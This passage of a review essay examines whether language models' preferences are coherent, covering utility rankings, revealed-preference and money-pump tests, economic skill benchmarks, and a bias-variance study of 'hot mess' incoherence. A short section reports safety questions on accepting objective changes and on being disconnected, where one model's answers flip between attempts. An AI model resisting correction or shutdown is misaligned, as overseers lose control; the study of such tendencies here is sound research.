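The null model leaves out the unequal noise that the Thurstonian model in *Utility Engineering* allows. With unequal noise, a model with a single ranking can break the strong rule. Suppose A, B and C have average values of 1, 0.5 and 0, with variances of 0.05 for A and B and 3.95 for C. The model then chooses A over B 94 percent of the time and B over C 60 percent of the time, but it chooses A over C only 69 percent of the time, while the strong rule requires at least 94 percent.

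So the test rejects a single ranking with equal noise, but not the exact model that *Utility Engineering* fitted. Some violations also count against that model. In the car dilemmas, GPT-OSS 20B sacrificed a male athlete more often than a male executive, and the executive more often than an old woman, but it strongly favored sacrificing the old woman over the athlete. Unequal variances can't explain this cycle, because in that model the option with the higher average value always wins more than half the time. The average shortfall doesn't show how many violations are cycles.

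#### Several rankings at once

Chawla and colleagues propose that a model's answers come from a mixture of several consistent rankings. They fitted a statistical model with up to five rankings and used it to predict choices between pairs not used in the fitting. In most cases, the mixture predicted at least as well as a single ranking. The gains were largest on half-lives and the car dilemmas.

On factual questions, several rankings probably reflect confusion about particular items. For DeepSeek-R1 14B, two of the fitted rankings put Denver, the 19th largest US city, in third place, while the most heavily weighted one put it 41st. On the car dilemmas, several rankings may reflect different moral views. Human respondents' answers also split into several rankings. The main one gave priority to children and pregnant women, while another gave priority to doctors and executives. Those answers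 came from many people, though, so there is little reason to expect them to form one ranking.

Several rankings can't fully explain the excess shortfalls. The fit found only one ranking for OLMo 3 7B on half-lives, yet its excess shortfall there, 0.077, was one of the largest. Gemma 4 31B also had only one ranking on the car dilemmas, with an excess of 0.033. Unequal noise could account for some of this. Another possibility is noise that affects several comparisons in the same way, which Chawla and colleagues say they can't rule out.

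A model with several rankings, each consistent on its own, could still lose money. It might pay a small fee to swap A for B when it uses one ranking, then pay again to swap back when it uses another. Each choice would make sense by one of the rankings, but an opponent who traded with the model repeatedly could collect both fees.

Numerical judgments raise the same problem. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate how much a person would pay for various items. If a model estimates that someone would pay $30 for a lamp and $50 for a chair, it should also judge that person to be indifferent between the chair and the lamp plus $20. They found that no single utility function could faithfully summarize the models' answers. However, the models were estimating another person's preferences, so the results don't directly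 show what the models themselves would choose.

### From stated preferences to effort

A model's consistent ranking of outcomes may still have little to do with what it does in other situations, as Zhou and Ackerman found when they offered models' preferred outcomes as prizes for good writing. For each comparison, a model wrote the same piece twice, once when offered an outcome from the top third of its own ranking and once when offered one from the bottom third.

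Three judge models compared the two versions in both orders without seeing the offers. Excluding ties, the 95 percent confidence interval for the favored side's win rate was 48.7 to 53.6 percent, and none of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable advantage. A small effect is still possible, especially since the judges called more than half of the 8,400 pairs a tie.

A null result like this could simply mean that the test can't detect better work. Zhou and Ackerman therefore changed other parts of the prompt:

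| Comparison | How often judges preferred the first version |
|---|---|
| Favored outcome or disfavored outcome | 51.2% |
| Urged to do its best or not | 76.8% |
| Told it is "world-class" or "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome or no outcome | 40.5% |

The models could clearly do better work, and the judges could recognize it. The last row shows that a sentence about consequences can affect writing quality. The models did worse work when told that winning would fund something harmful, such as a cause their training had probably taught them to avoid.

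Larger differences in utility didn't reliably help either. In the tenth of comparisons with the widest gap, the favored side won 57.3 percent of the time, but the win rate didn't rise steadily across the other groups. Reasoning also made no difference when the team tried it on the essays. Even the prospect of saving 1,000 lives didn't produce better work than a competition with no stated prize.

The models' preferences could still be coherent. A translator who prefers one charity to another may work equally carefully for both, out of professional habit or a belief that clients deserve equal treatment. A model trained as an assistant could do the same. But then the fitted utilities leave out something that strongly affects how the model acts, so they can't serve as the single utility function that ideal agency requires.

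Other studies suggest that the gap depends on how researchers measure preferences. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compared models' answers in standard preference tasks with their choices in strategic games. The answers implied more concern for the partner's payoff and for the environment than the choices did. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) instead estimated preferences from choices between actions with uncertain outcomes. These estimates described the models' later actions substantially better than the models' stated preferences did. Preferences may therefore carry over better when the test resembles the later task.

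### Coherence and model size

Ajayi and colleagues conclude that their results don't support the claim that coherence rises with scale. Their best evidence is that GPT-5.4 Mini scored higher than the full GPT-5.4, by 13 points without reasoning and 16 points with it. Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 3B scored 60.0 and 58.2 percent without reasoning, about the same as the full GPT-5.4 with reasoning.

The GPT-5.4 family strongly influences this conclusion because it accounts for six of the 16 configurations. Among the other chat models tested without reasoning, GLM-4.5-Hybrid, Opus 4.6 and Nemotron-3-Super all scored between 72 and 80 percent, well above the two small models. From those five alone, one would probably conclude that coherence rises with capability, although the flat curves of Opus 4.6 would make its place uncertain.

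Size is also hard to separate from training. Developers often make small models by distillation, which means training them on a larger model's outputs. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that this may itself make the small models more coherent. If so, the comparison between Mini and the full GPT-5.4 is weak evidence of what would happen if only the size changed.

The table compares older and newer models from two families, using results from Chawla and colleagues. The newer models are also larger. The numbers are the excess shortfall from the test of strong stochastic transitivity, so lower is better.

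| Task | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen 2.5 14B | Qwen 3.6 35B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City populations | 0.024 | 0.011 | 0.030 | 0.0002 |
| Half-lives | 0.041 | 0.031 | 0.055 | – |
| Jokes | 0.028 | 0.011 | 0.038 | 0.017 |
| Car dilemmas | 0.086 | 0.033 | 0.039 | 0.086 |

On fixed tasks, the newer models often did better under the stricter test. The newer Gemma model improved on all four tasks. The newer Qwen model improved on cities and jokes, but its excess on the car dilemmas more than doubled.

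The team chose half-lives as the harder of the two factual tasks, and all six models with results on both had a larger excess on half-lives. From the older Gemma model to the newer one, the excess fell by about half on cities but by only a quarter on half-lives. The excess was 0.024 for the older model on cities and 0.031 for the newer one on half-lives, so the trend can reverse if the questions get harder as models improve. This comparison involves only two models, and the tasks differ in subject as well as difficulty.

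The version of *Utility Engineering* published at the NeurIPS conference in 2025 came out before these three studies, so it doesn't reply to them directly, but its results do answer one of their general objections. Ajayi and colleagues argue, following some philosophers, that it is easy to fit a utility function to a set of choices. But in *Utility Engineering*, utilities fitted to random answers predicted only 50.3 percent of held-out choices, while those fitted to GPT-4o's answers predicted 92.0 percent. A good fit is therefore evidence that a model's choices have real structure. *Utility Engineering* also found that larger models more often name their highest-utility option in open-ended questions. This suggests that the structure extends beyond choices between A and B, though naming an option takes no extra effort.

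*Utility Engineering* measured how well one broad ranking fits a model's choices on a fixed set of outcomes, and the claim that coherence rises with scale still holds for that measure. The stricter tests give much weaker support for extending the claim to fine distinctions, to a single ranking behind every answer, or to effort to bring about preferred outcomes. Ladders could test fine distinctions at matched difficulty. A tester could add finer steps until each model ordered neighboring steps correctly only three quarters of the time, halfway between chance and perfection, and then compare how often the models' curves fall.

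## Spending and risk choices in economic tests

Economists often study what a person buys instead of asking which of two outcomes the person prefers. Each purchase is evidence of how the buyer ranks it against every other combination of goods they could have afforded with the same money. Economists use this approach, called *revealed preference*, to test whether any utility function could explain a set of purchases.

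### Purchases that no utility function explains

Suppose tea costs 1 and coffee costs 2, and a model with 10 to spend buys 2 teas and 4 coffees. Later tea costs 2 and coffee costs 1, and with another 10 the model buys 4 teas and 2 coffees. In each round, the model spent 10 on a basket that it turned down in the other round, when that basket cost only 8.

The *Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference* rules this out. A buyer reveals a preference for basket A over basket B by choosing A when B is affordable. The preference can also be indirect, if the buyer reveals a preference for A over C and for C over B. In either case, the axiom requires that A cost at least as much as B whenever the buyer chooses B.

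According to Afriat's theorem, purchases satisfy this axiom if and only if there is a utility function for which each purchase was the best the budget allowed. This function can always be chosen so that it rises with every good and has diminishing returns. Like de Finetti's theorem for probabilities, the result holds in both directions. Andrews points out that if a model passes, no further test of the same purchases can show that it was irrational in this sense.

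The theorem also gives a practical check. For each round t, a computer looks for a utility uₜ and a positive value of money λₜ such that, for every other round s,

uₛ − uₜ ≤ λₜ × (cost of basket s at round t's prices − amount spent in round t)

In the tea and coffee example, this requires u₂ − u₁ ≤ −2λ₁ and u₁ − u₂ ≤ −2λ₂. Each basket would have to be worth less than the other, so no utility function fits.

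### The efficiency index and the money pump index

The *critical cost efficiency index* measures how serious a violation is. A rejected basket counts as affordable only if it cost at most a share e of what the buyer spent, and the index is the largest e at which the contradiction disappears. In the example, each rejected basket cost 80 percent of the budget, so the index is 0.8. An index of 1 normally means the purchases are consistent.

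The *money pump index* measures what an opponent could gain by trading with the model, as a share of the model's spending. An opponent who can trade at both rounds' prices can buy 4 teas and 2 coffees for 8 at the first round's prices and sell them to the model for 10 at the second round's. The opponent can also buy 2 teas and 4 coffees for 8 at the second round's prices and sell them to the model for 10 at the first round's. The opponent gains 4 in total and the model spends 20, so the index is 0.2. With more rounds there can be many such cycles, and a tester has to decide whether to report the average or the worst.

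The two indices can disagree. Suppose the model had spent 11 in the second round, on 4 teas and 3 coffees. That basket would have cost exactly 10 in the first round, so it was only just affordable. The choices would still violate the axiom, because the first basket cost only 8 in the second round. But the slightest reduction in e removes the contradiction, so the efficiency index is 1, while the money pump index is 3/21, or about 0.14. If the model had instead bought 3.99 teas and 3.02 coffees, also for 11, there would be no violation and the money pump index would be zero. Andrews proves that drawing prices at random avoids such exact ties, as long as the model spends its whole budget.

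### How often a random chooser passes

A high score means little if a model that chose at random would also get one. In the original example, a model that spent a random share of each of the two budgets on tea would break the axiom only if it spent less than a third of its money on the cheaper drink in both rounds. That happens one time in nine, so the model would pass 89 percent of the time, and its average efficiency index would be 0.98.

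A test's *power* is its chance of catching a random chooser, and it depends on how the budgets overlap. If the second budget is larger at the same prices, the budget lines never cross and no pair of choices can violate the axiom. A violation is possible only if the lines cross, so that each round offers options the other doesn't.

Adding rounds quickly increases the test's power, because every pair of purchases is another chance for a contradiction. Ten budgets make 45 pairs. If a random chooser had a one-in-nine chance of contradicting itself on each pair, independently of the others, only about half a percent of random choosers would pass. Adding goods allows new kinds of violation. With two goods, any violation shows up in some pair of purchases, but with three or more, purchases can form a cycle even though no two of them contradict each other.

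As with options that are close in value, similar prices make violations more common but waste less money. If the two prices swap between rounds and are 1 and 1.1 instead of 1 and 2, a random chooser violates the axiom 23 percent of the time, but its efficiency index can't fall below 0.91. Efficiency scores from tests with different prices are therefore not directly comparable.

In an early study of language models, *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (2023), Chen and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 budgets to divide in decisions about risk, time, food and sharing with others. Andrews reports that the model's average efficiency index was above 0.997 in every area, higher than people scored in comparable experiments. Chen and colleagues showed that their tests had enough power for their purposes, so random choice is not a good explanation for the high scores. But the tests used only two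 goods and a fairly small number of budgets, and they left later models almost no room to improve.

A model can also pass by following a trivial rule. If it always spends half its money on each good, its purchases fit a utility function perfectly, however many budgets the tester adds. Andrews suggests giving a model the same budgets in different words and counting any contradictions between its answers, which could show whether the rule is stable. He also cites a 2025 study by Wen in which asking models to play specialists, such as an economist or a biotechnology expert, made their purchases substantially less consistent.

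### Economic skills graded by difficulty

Economic tests can also check whether a model has the skills that good choices require. *STEER* (Raman, Amouyal and colleagues, 2024) divides economic rationality into 64 skills, from arithmetic to designing auctions. It includes multiple-choice questions for 49 of them, sorted into school-style grade levels. A graph shows which skills depend on others. For example, a model must be able to compare payoffs to choose the best reply to an opponent's move.

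Larger models scored higher. GPT-4 Turbo answered 64 percent of the questions correctly, Llama 2 70B 42 percent and Llama 2 7B 9 percent. Models with fewer than 40 billion parameters did not reliably beat random guessing. Scores fell as the grade level rose. GPT-4 Turbo closed three quarters of the gap between guessing and a perfect score on the easiest questions, about half in grades 3 and 4, and almost none from grade 9 on. GPT-3.5 Turbo was already doing no better than guessing at grade 7.

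The grades are a rough measure of difficulty because Raman and colleagues chose them by judgment. Many grade 9 questions also introduce tables of payoffs, so part of the drop may come from the format. Models nearly always did worse on an advanced skill than on the skills it depends on. In one notable exception, they were better at finding an equilibrium of a game than at a simpler step that should help them find it. The team took this as a sign that its equilibrium questions were not testing the skill properly.

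STEER tests accuracy more than coherence, because every question has an answer marked as correct. Some of these answers assume that a rational agent cares only about the average payoff. By that standard, a model that takes a guaranteed $45 over a 50% chance of $100 would be wrong, even if it made all such choices consistently and had a reasonable utility function for money.

*STEER-ME* (Raman, Lundy and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up on markets, defined another 58 skills and tested 27 models. Size alone no longer predicted success, and most large models did badly on at least a few skills. The best model was o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length, though the team tested it on only 13 skills. Basic skills again mattered for harder ones. Models that calculated well with exponents lost less accuracy when an economic problem involved exponents.

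The multiple-choice format made some questions easier. When the team asked how much a firm should invest or how many workers it should hire to maximize profit, models often tried each answer option and picked the one with the highest profit. GPT-4o got 33.2 percent of these questions right when it could see the options while reasoning, but 27.1 percent when it saw them only afterward, close to the score expected from guessing. When models had to write their own answers, none got more than 10 percent right. Models can't use this shortcut when dividing a budget, because they aren't given a list of amounts to try.

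Some STEER questions have since become easy enough to serve as an entry requirement. *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs* (Fish, Sosa and Murthy, 2026) tested 54 models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Only 29 qualified for the main analysis, which required a model to answer at least 95 percent of STEER's questions about risk correctly and to give reliable answers in the study's own tests. The team later added seven newer models, two of which, Kimi K3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, did not qualify.

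The reliability tests included choices between a gamble and a guaranteed amount that rose step by step. A consistent chooser takes the gamble until the guaranteed amount is high enough and then switches once. The team measured how far each model's answers departed from this pattern. It also tested stability by measuring how much answers to surveys and requests for advice varied between attempts. More capable models were more reliable on all eight sets of questions, although the evidence was weaker for gambles with small prizes. This supports the convergence claim, but only on tests of fixed difficulty.

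Good arithmetic could explain part of the result. Fish and colleagues found that many models treat a gamble for $10 as a math problem and choose the option with the higher average payoff. Such a model switches exactly once, but its choices reveal little about its attitude to risk. The models differed only at stakes of about $1,000 or more. For example, when offered a choice between $30,000 for certain and a 1 percent chance of $10 million, Claude Opus 5 took the certain money and Grok 4.20 took the gamble.

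A model's choices in even these larger gambles did not predict whether it would give people risky advice about personal dilemmas, such as whether to change careers, but its answers to a survey about activities like skydiving did. People showed a similar pattern when they rated advice, so it isn't unique to language models.

### Reasoning and the expected-utility axioms

Reasoning helped on economic tests even before developers trained models to reason. When Raman and colleagues asked GPT-4 Turbo to explain its reasoning, its score on questions about the *certainty effect*, the tendency to overvalue sure gains, rose from 0.08 to 0.51. A score of 0 is random guessing and 1 is perfect.

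In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether models satisfy the axioms of completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence. Models from several families satisfied them more often when they reasoned before answering. The team concluded that without reasoning, models often fail even basic requirements of rationality, so it limited its later analysis to models that reason.

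Most of that analysis used Qwen3-4B, a small model. With reasoning, it nearly always took a gamble if the average payoff was higher than the certain amount, and refused if it was lower. It also took stated probabilities almost exactly at face value, whereas people tend to overweight small ones.

Some of its other choices were less sensible. It named a lower price for the same object as a seller than as a buyer. People usually do the opposite, which makes them miss some good trades but doesn't make them easy to exploit. If a model will sell a mug for 4 and buy it for 6, an opponent can buy the mug, sell it back and keep 2. Other reasoning models showed similar trends. Qwen3-4B also demanded less compensation for waiting longer, although the larger Qwen3-8B did not.

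Reasoning can also lead a model away from an easy answer. In one transcript, the team asked Qwen3-8B whether it would prefer $20 or $30. After a long discussion of whether an AI can receive money, it said it was indifferent. Counting this as a preference would imply that the model doesn't care about money, but the model may not have accepted the premise of the question.

Irrelevant context made the choices less coherent. Prompts that told a model to act afraid or angry modestly reduced how often it satisfied the axioms, and stronger prompts had a larger effect. Even a prompt for mild fear made Qwen3-4B refuse every gamble, regardless of the payoff. Consistent risk aversion would not violate the axioms by itself, but a model whose attitude to risk changes with the user's tone has no single utility function across conversations.

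### Options that should not matter

Adding an option that nobody should want is another way to make a choice harder. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* asked 12 models to choose between investments described by their average return and the spread of possible returns. The models answered with a single letter, without reasoning. All 12 reliably chose an investment with a higher return and lower risk. Their choices were also mostly transitive, with scores from 0.857 for Claude 4.5 Haiku to 1.

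The study then added a third investment, C, that was worse than both A and B. If the models valued A and B independently of the rest of the menu, the odds of choosing A over B would stay the same. The study scored the stability of these odds from 0 to 1, where 1 means no change. If the odds change by a factor of r, the score is 2/(1 + r). For example, if adding C moves the odds from 3:1 to 1:1, r is 3 and the score is 0.5. The models' average scores ranged from 0.122 to 0.920.

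A model can score low even when its choices barely change. If its odds of picking A over B fall from 1,000:1 to 100:1, the score is only 0.18, yet the model still picks A 99 percent of the time. The measure therefore penalizes models with strong preferences. This affects the comparison between smaller and larger models, because the larger ones in this study were more decisive.

The table shows the change in average return that would have had the same effect on each model's odds as adding C. Each figure is the change in log odds from adding C, divided by the study's estimate of how much one extra percentage point of average return changes that model's log odds. The results are rough because they are calculated from average scores.

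| Model | Score for ignoring C | Effect of adding C, as a change in return |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.920 | 4.1 points |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.763 | 3.0 points |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.327 | 6.6 points |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.122 | 1.8 points |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.644 | 2.4 points |
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.322 | 2.6 points |

The larger model in each of the three pairs is less coherent by the study's score. When the effect is measured as a change in return, however, the extra option affects the larger Llama and Gemma models less than the smaller ones, and it affects the two Qwen models about equally. Neither measure shows that a change of several points is harmless, because it could reverse a choice between two investments that the model values almost equally. An opponent who controls the options offered could look for such cases.

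### Testing beliefs and preferences together

A model could have coherent probabilities and consistent spending but fail to combine them. To detect this, Andrews proposes a test that Echenique and Saito published in 2015. The model divides a budget between tickets that pay out in different circumstances, such as rain or dry weather, and repeats this several times at different prices. The test checks whether one set of probabilities and one utility function could explain all the purchases. It assumes that extra money never becomes more valuable as someone gets richer.

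Suppose rain tickets cost 2 and dry tickets cost 1, and the model spends 10 on 4 rain tickets and 2 dry ones. Then the prices swap, its budget doubles, and it spends 20 on 4 rain tickets and 8 dry ones. These purchases satisfy the Generalized Axiom because the model could not have afforded the second basket in the first round. If asked for probabilities, the model may answer 0.5 for rain and 0.5 for dry weather, which allows no Dutch book, so it would pass both tests.

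But no single probability of rain can explain both purchases. In the first round, the model bought more rain tickets at twice the price of dry tickets. Under the assumption about money, this makes sense only if rain is at least twice as likely as dry weather. In the second round, it bought more dry tickets at twice the price of rain tickets, which makes sense only if dry weather is at least twice as likely as rain.

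The general test looks for contradictions like this in longer chains of purchases. Andrews also proposes a measure of how large a contradiction is, which works like the efficiency index. One payout counts as larger than another only if it is still larger after being multiplied by e, and the measure is the highest value of e at which the contradiction disappears. In the example, the larger payouts are twice the smaller ones, so the measure is 0.5.

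A model can fail this test without showing bad judgment. Money might be more useful to someone in wet weather than in dry weather, and a version of the test allows for that. A model may also prefer gambles with known odds to those with unknown odds, as Qwen3-4B strongly did in the experiments by Tak and colleagues. An ideal agent wouldn't have this preference, but some people consider it reasonable caution.

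In August 2026, Andrews knew of no study that had run the joint test on a language model. A tester could make the test harder by adding more circumstances, rounds and budgets of different sizes. But a model that always spent half its money on each ticket would still pass, because its spending would be consistent with believing that rain and dry weather are equally likely. The tester would also need to ask for the model's probabilities and compare them with its purchases. If the model gives rain a 90 percent probability and still splits its money evenly at every price, that probability does not explain its spending.

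## Systematic and random errors on easy and hard tasks

Tests of forecasts, preferences and purchases check whether a model's answers fit together. Another approach is to check whether the model makes the same mistakes every time. Consistent and inconsistent failures call for different safety precautions. A model that consistently does the wrong thing could be pursuing a goal its developers didn't intend. A model that fails differently on every attempt probably isn't pursuing any one goal when it fails, although it can still do a lot of damage.

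### A survey about intelligence and coherence

Many arguments about the danger of superintelligent AI assume that it would pursue one goal very consistently. In a blog post, the machine-learning researcher Sohl-Dickstein (2023) pointed out that people, apparently the smartest creatures on Earth, often undermine their own aims. He proposed the *hot mess theory*, which holds that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently. If so, smarter systems might fail in less consistent ways.

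To test the theory, Sohl-Dickstein recruited 14 acquaintances who had done research in neuroscience, machine learning or both. Four people each listed one type of entity (machine-learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people or institutions), for a total of 60. Five people ranked all 60 by intelligence and six ranked them by coherence. Nobody did both rankings, and he didn't tell them his hypothesis. Among living creatures, organizations and machine-learning models alike, entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

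Sohl-Dickstein called this a pilot experiment because it surveyed a small group with similar backgrounds. The raters mostly agreed about intelligence, but their coherence rankings differed widely. One likely reason is that he had explained coherence in three ways: how well a single fixed utility function explains the entity's behavior, how well the behavior fits a consistent set of goals, and how far the entity avoids undermining itself. A simple organism rates highly on the first just because a short description covers nearly everything it does. He also noted that people may see less coherence in smarter entities because they can't follow those entities' plans.

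The choice of entities could have produced the trend among organizations. A company can become well known because it has very clever staff or because it is unusually focused. Companies with neither quality are rarely chosen. So among well-known companies, those with less of one quality will tend to have more of the other, even if the two are unrelated among companies in general.

A less coherent agent can still be more effective. Sohl-Dickstein suggested that an agent's effective capability is roughly its raw capability multiplied by the share of it that the agent applies coherently. If raw capability rises from 10 to 30 while that share falls from 0.8 to 0.5, effective capability still rises from 8 to 15.

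### Squared bias and variance

Hägele and colleagues, who included Sohl-Dickstein, replaced these opinions with a measurement. They split a model's error into two parts.

Suppose the right answer to a question is 10. One model answers 12 on all four attempts, and another answers 8, 12, 8 and 12. Every answer is off by 2, so both models have an average squared error of 4. But the first model's average answer is wrong by 2 and its answers never vary, while the second model's average answer is exactly right and all its error comes from variation. In general,

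error = squared bias + variance

Squared bias is the squared distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance is the average squared distance between the model's individual answers and their own average. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance:

error-incoherence = variance / (squared bias + variance)

It is 0 for the model that always answers 12, and 1 for the model that alternates between 8 and 12.

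Because it is a share, error-incoherence can rise while a model improves in every respect, as in this invented example.

| | Squared bias | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| Stronger model | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

The stronger model's error is a sixth of the weaker model's, and its answers vary less. Its error-incoherence is higher only because squared bias fell more than variance, by a factor of eight compared with four.

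When each attempt either passes or fails and all tests have equal weight, error-incoherence is the chance that a randomly chosen failure would have been a pass on another attempt. For example, if a model passes a software test in 70 percent of runs, its squared bias on that test is 0.3² = 0.09 and its variance is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Its error-incoherence is then 0.21/(0.09 + 0.21) = 0.70, the same as its pass rate.

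### Science, software and safety questions

The team ran its experiments in summer 2025, mainly with Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the open-weight Qwen3 family. The models answered multiple-choice questions from GPQA, which covers graduate-level science, and MMLU, which covers general knowledge. Each model answered every question 30 times, three times with each of ten sets of worked examples. The newest models gave a probability for each option instead of picking one, so that they could express doubt. The team then sorted the questions by how long a model had reasoned about them. On questions that took more reasoning, models were less accurate and variance made up a larger share of their error.

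The results were similar for software. The team ran each model 30 times on the 500 programming tasks in SWE-bench Verified, allowing up to 250 messages and an hour per task, and counted how many of a project's automatic tests passed. The more actions the models took, the higher their error-incoherence.

A third set of experiments used questions about safety, such as whether a model would accept changes to its objectives. Error-incoherence again generally grew with the length of reasoning. In an extreme case, Claude Sonnet 4 switched between two answers on almost every attempt at a question about being disconnected. But these results were noisier, and the team's fuller charts omit question sets without a noticeable trend, which makes the pattern look more regular than it was. The team also had models answer in their own words instead of choosing from options. There was then no correct answer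 from which to calculate bias, so the team measured only how much the replies differed in meaning. With a few exceptions, replies varied more when models reasoned for longer.

#### Length and difficulty

These comparisons use reasoning length as a stand-in for difficulty, which is riskier than using a measure that doesn't depend on the models' behavior. GPQA comes with difficulty ratings from people, but average reasoning length was about the same in its three hardest categories. However, different models tended to reason longer about the same questions, so length seems to reflect a property of the questions themselves, though not necessarily what makes them hard for people.

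To hold the question constant, the team split each model's attempts at a question into a longer and a shorter half. On GPQA, the two halves were about equally accurate, but the longer half had much higher error-incoherence. On SWE-bench, runs with more actions also scored about as well as those with fewer, but had more error-incoherence.

This still doesn't show that long reasoning makes a model less consistent. On many questions, a short plausible argument may lead to only one or two of the options, while a long one can lead to any of them. Answers from longer attempts would then vary more because of the question, whichever model answered it.

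The team also deliberately changed the length of reasoning by raising the user-set reasoning budget. Larger budgets made the models more accurate on GPQA and slightly lowered error-incoherence for all except Claude Sonnet 4. If long reasoning itself made errors less consistent, larger budgets should have raised error-incoherence. It seems more likely that an unusually long attempt is a sign that something has gone wrong.

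Hägele and colleagues suspect that larger budgets help models notice and correct mistakes. To look for signs of this, they counted how often Qwen3 models wrote "Wait" while reasoning. The count had no clear relation to error-incoherence on GPQA, but on MMLU, error-incoherence was higher on questions where the models wrote "Wait" more often, perhaps because they second-guessed themselves too much.

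#### Averaging answers

Averaging several answers reduces variance but not bias. The team collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance was inversely proportional to group size, while squared bias stayed the same. If variance and squared bias both start at 0.05, averaging ten answers cuts variance to 0.005 and error-incoherence from 0.50 to 0.09, but total error falls only from 0.10 to 0.055.

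Averaging is often impossible for agents that act in the world. For example, an agent can't average an email it has already sent with nine other drafts. Averaging also does little for a model that makes the same mistake every time, as GPT-OSS-120B mostly did when it contradicted itself about stock returns.

### Qwen3 models on easy and hard questions

The most informative experiment varied both model size and question difficulty. The team took 100 MMLU questions from each subject, 5,700 in all, and sorted them into five groups by how long Qwen3 32B had reasoned about them. They then measured squared bias and variance for each size of Qwen3 model in each group.

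Squared bias and variance both fell as models got larger. Squared bias fell about equally steeply in every group, while variance fell steeply on easy questions but much more slowly on hard ones. Error-incoherence fell on easy questions because variance shrank faster than squared bias. On the hardest questions, variance shrank more slowly than squared bias, so error-incoherence stayed level or rose, though the trend was noisy.

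Suppose that squared bias and variance both follow power laws, so that a model with N parameters has squared bias B · N^−β and variance W · N^−ν. The ratio of variance to squared bias is then

(W / B) · N^(β − ν)

If ν is larger than β, this ratio falls as models grow, and error-incoherence falls with it. If ν is smaller, both rise. The example below uses invented numbers for a model that becomes 16 times larger. The exponent β is 0.5 on both easy and hard questions, while ν is 0.75 on the easy ones and 0.25 on the hard ones.

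| | Squared bias | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy questions, small model | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.50 |
| Easy questions, large model | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.015 | 0.33 |
| Hard questions, small model | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Hard questions, large model | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.67 |

On the hard questions, the large model has half the variance of the small one and well under half the error. Its error-incoherence is higher because variance falls by a smaller proportion than bias. If the trend continued, most of the remaining mistakes on hard questions would be ones the model makes on some attempts but not others.

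Mistakes in the answer key could have a similar effect, since the team assumed there weren't any. A strong model that correctly answers a question with a wrong key looks consistently wrong, which adds to its bias. On easy questions, where strong models make few real errors, this could lower their error-incoherence. But squared bias fell about as steeply on easy questions as on hard ones, so the effect was probably small.

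The team got similar results for Qwen3 on GPQA, and found that reasoning length predicted error-incoherence better than model size did. It then repeated the MMLU experiment with Gemma 3 and Llama 3, which are not reasoning models and had to be prompted to work step by step. For Gemma 3, error-incoherence fell with size in four of the five groups and rose slightly in the hardest. For Llama 3, it did not rise with size in any group.

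The original abstract of the "Hot Mess" paper stressed the settings in which larger models were more incoherent. RobertM (2026) called this selective in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, because error-incoherence stayed level or fell with model size in most experiments. He thought the rises for Qwen3 looked like noise. One of the paper's authors replied that the conclusion depends on how much weight each experiment gets, and that two of the three settings in a summary chart showed a clear rise.

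Those two settings were the 2023 survey and an experiment with tiny networks. Both are much weaker evidence about language models than the benchmark questions. To include the survey, the team converted low coherence ranks into high error-incoherence ranks. But the raters had judged how well an entity's behavior fits a set of goals, not how its errors vary.

### Accuracy and the share of variance

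A more basic problem is how the team calculated error-incoherence on multiple-choice questions. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues, 2026) showed that the measure tends to rise as models become more accurate, even if they change their answers less often.

The open-weight models answered with a single letter, which the team treated as a probability of 1 for that option and 0 for the others. Its main measure of error uses the logarithm of the probability that an answer gives to the correct option. Since the logarithm of 0 is infinite, the team replaced 0 with about one in a trillion. Every wrong answer then costs about 27.6. Let g be the share of a model's answers that are right, and m the share that match its most common answer. Graham and colleagues derived these approximations:

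- Error ≈ 27.6 × (1 − g)
- Squared bias ≈ 27.6 × (m − g)
- Variance ≈ 27.6 × (1 − m)

If the most common answer is the right one, m equals g and the bias disappears. Error-incoherence is then close to 1, however rarely the model gets the question wrong. In one of their examples, a model that answers correctly eight times out of nine scores 1.000. If it gives the same wrong answer eight times and the right one once, it scores 0.125. A model that spreads its nine answers evenly over three options scores 0.940, less than the model that is nearly always right.

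For a whole set of questions, error-incoherence is roughly the number of answers that differ from the model's usual answer, divided by the number that are wrong. Suppose two models answer ten questions 30 times each:

- The small model gets five questions right on 24 of 30 attempts, and gives the same wrong answer every time on the other five. It departs from its usual answer 30 times and is wrong 180 times, so its error-incoherence is 0.17.
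- The large model gets nine questions right on 28 of 30 attempts, and gives the same wrong answer every time on the tenth. It departs from its usual answer 18 times and is wrong 48 times, so its error-incoherence is 0.38.

The large model is more consistent and much more accurate, but its error-incoherence is more than twice as high.

Graham and colleagues then applied four other measures to the same data. They calculated how often two answers to a question disagree, how often an answer differs from the model's most common one, how often a model misses a question it usually gets right, and entropy, which is higher when answers are spread more evenly over the options. All four fell from the smallest model to the largest in Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3, both on the hardest fifth of the MMLU questions and on GPQA. Error-incoherence, however, was higher for the largest model than for the smallest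 in Qwen3 and Gemma 3.

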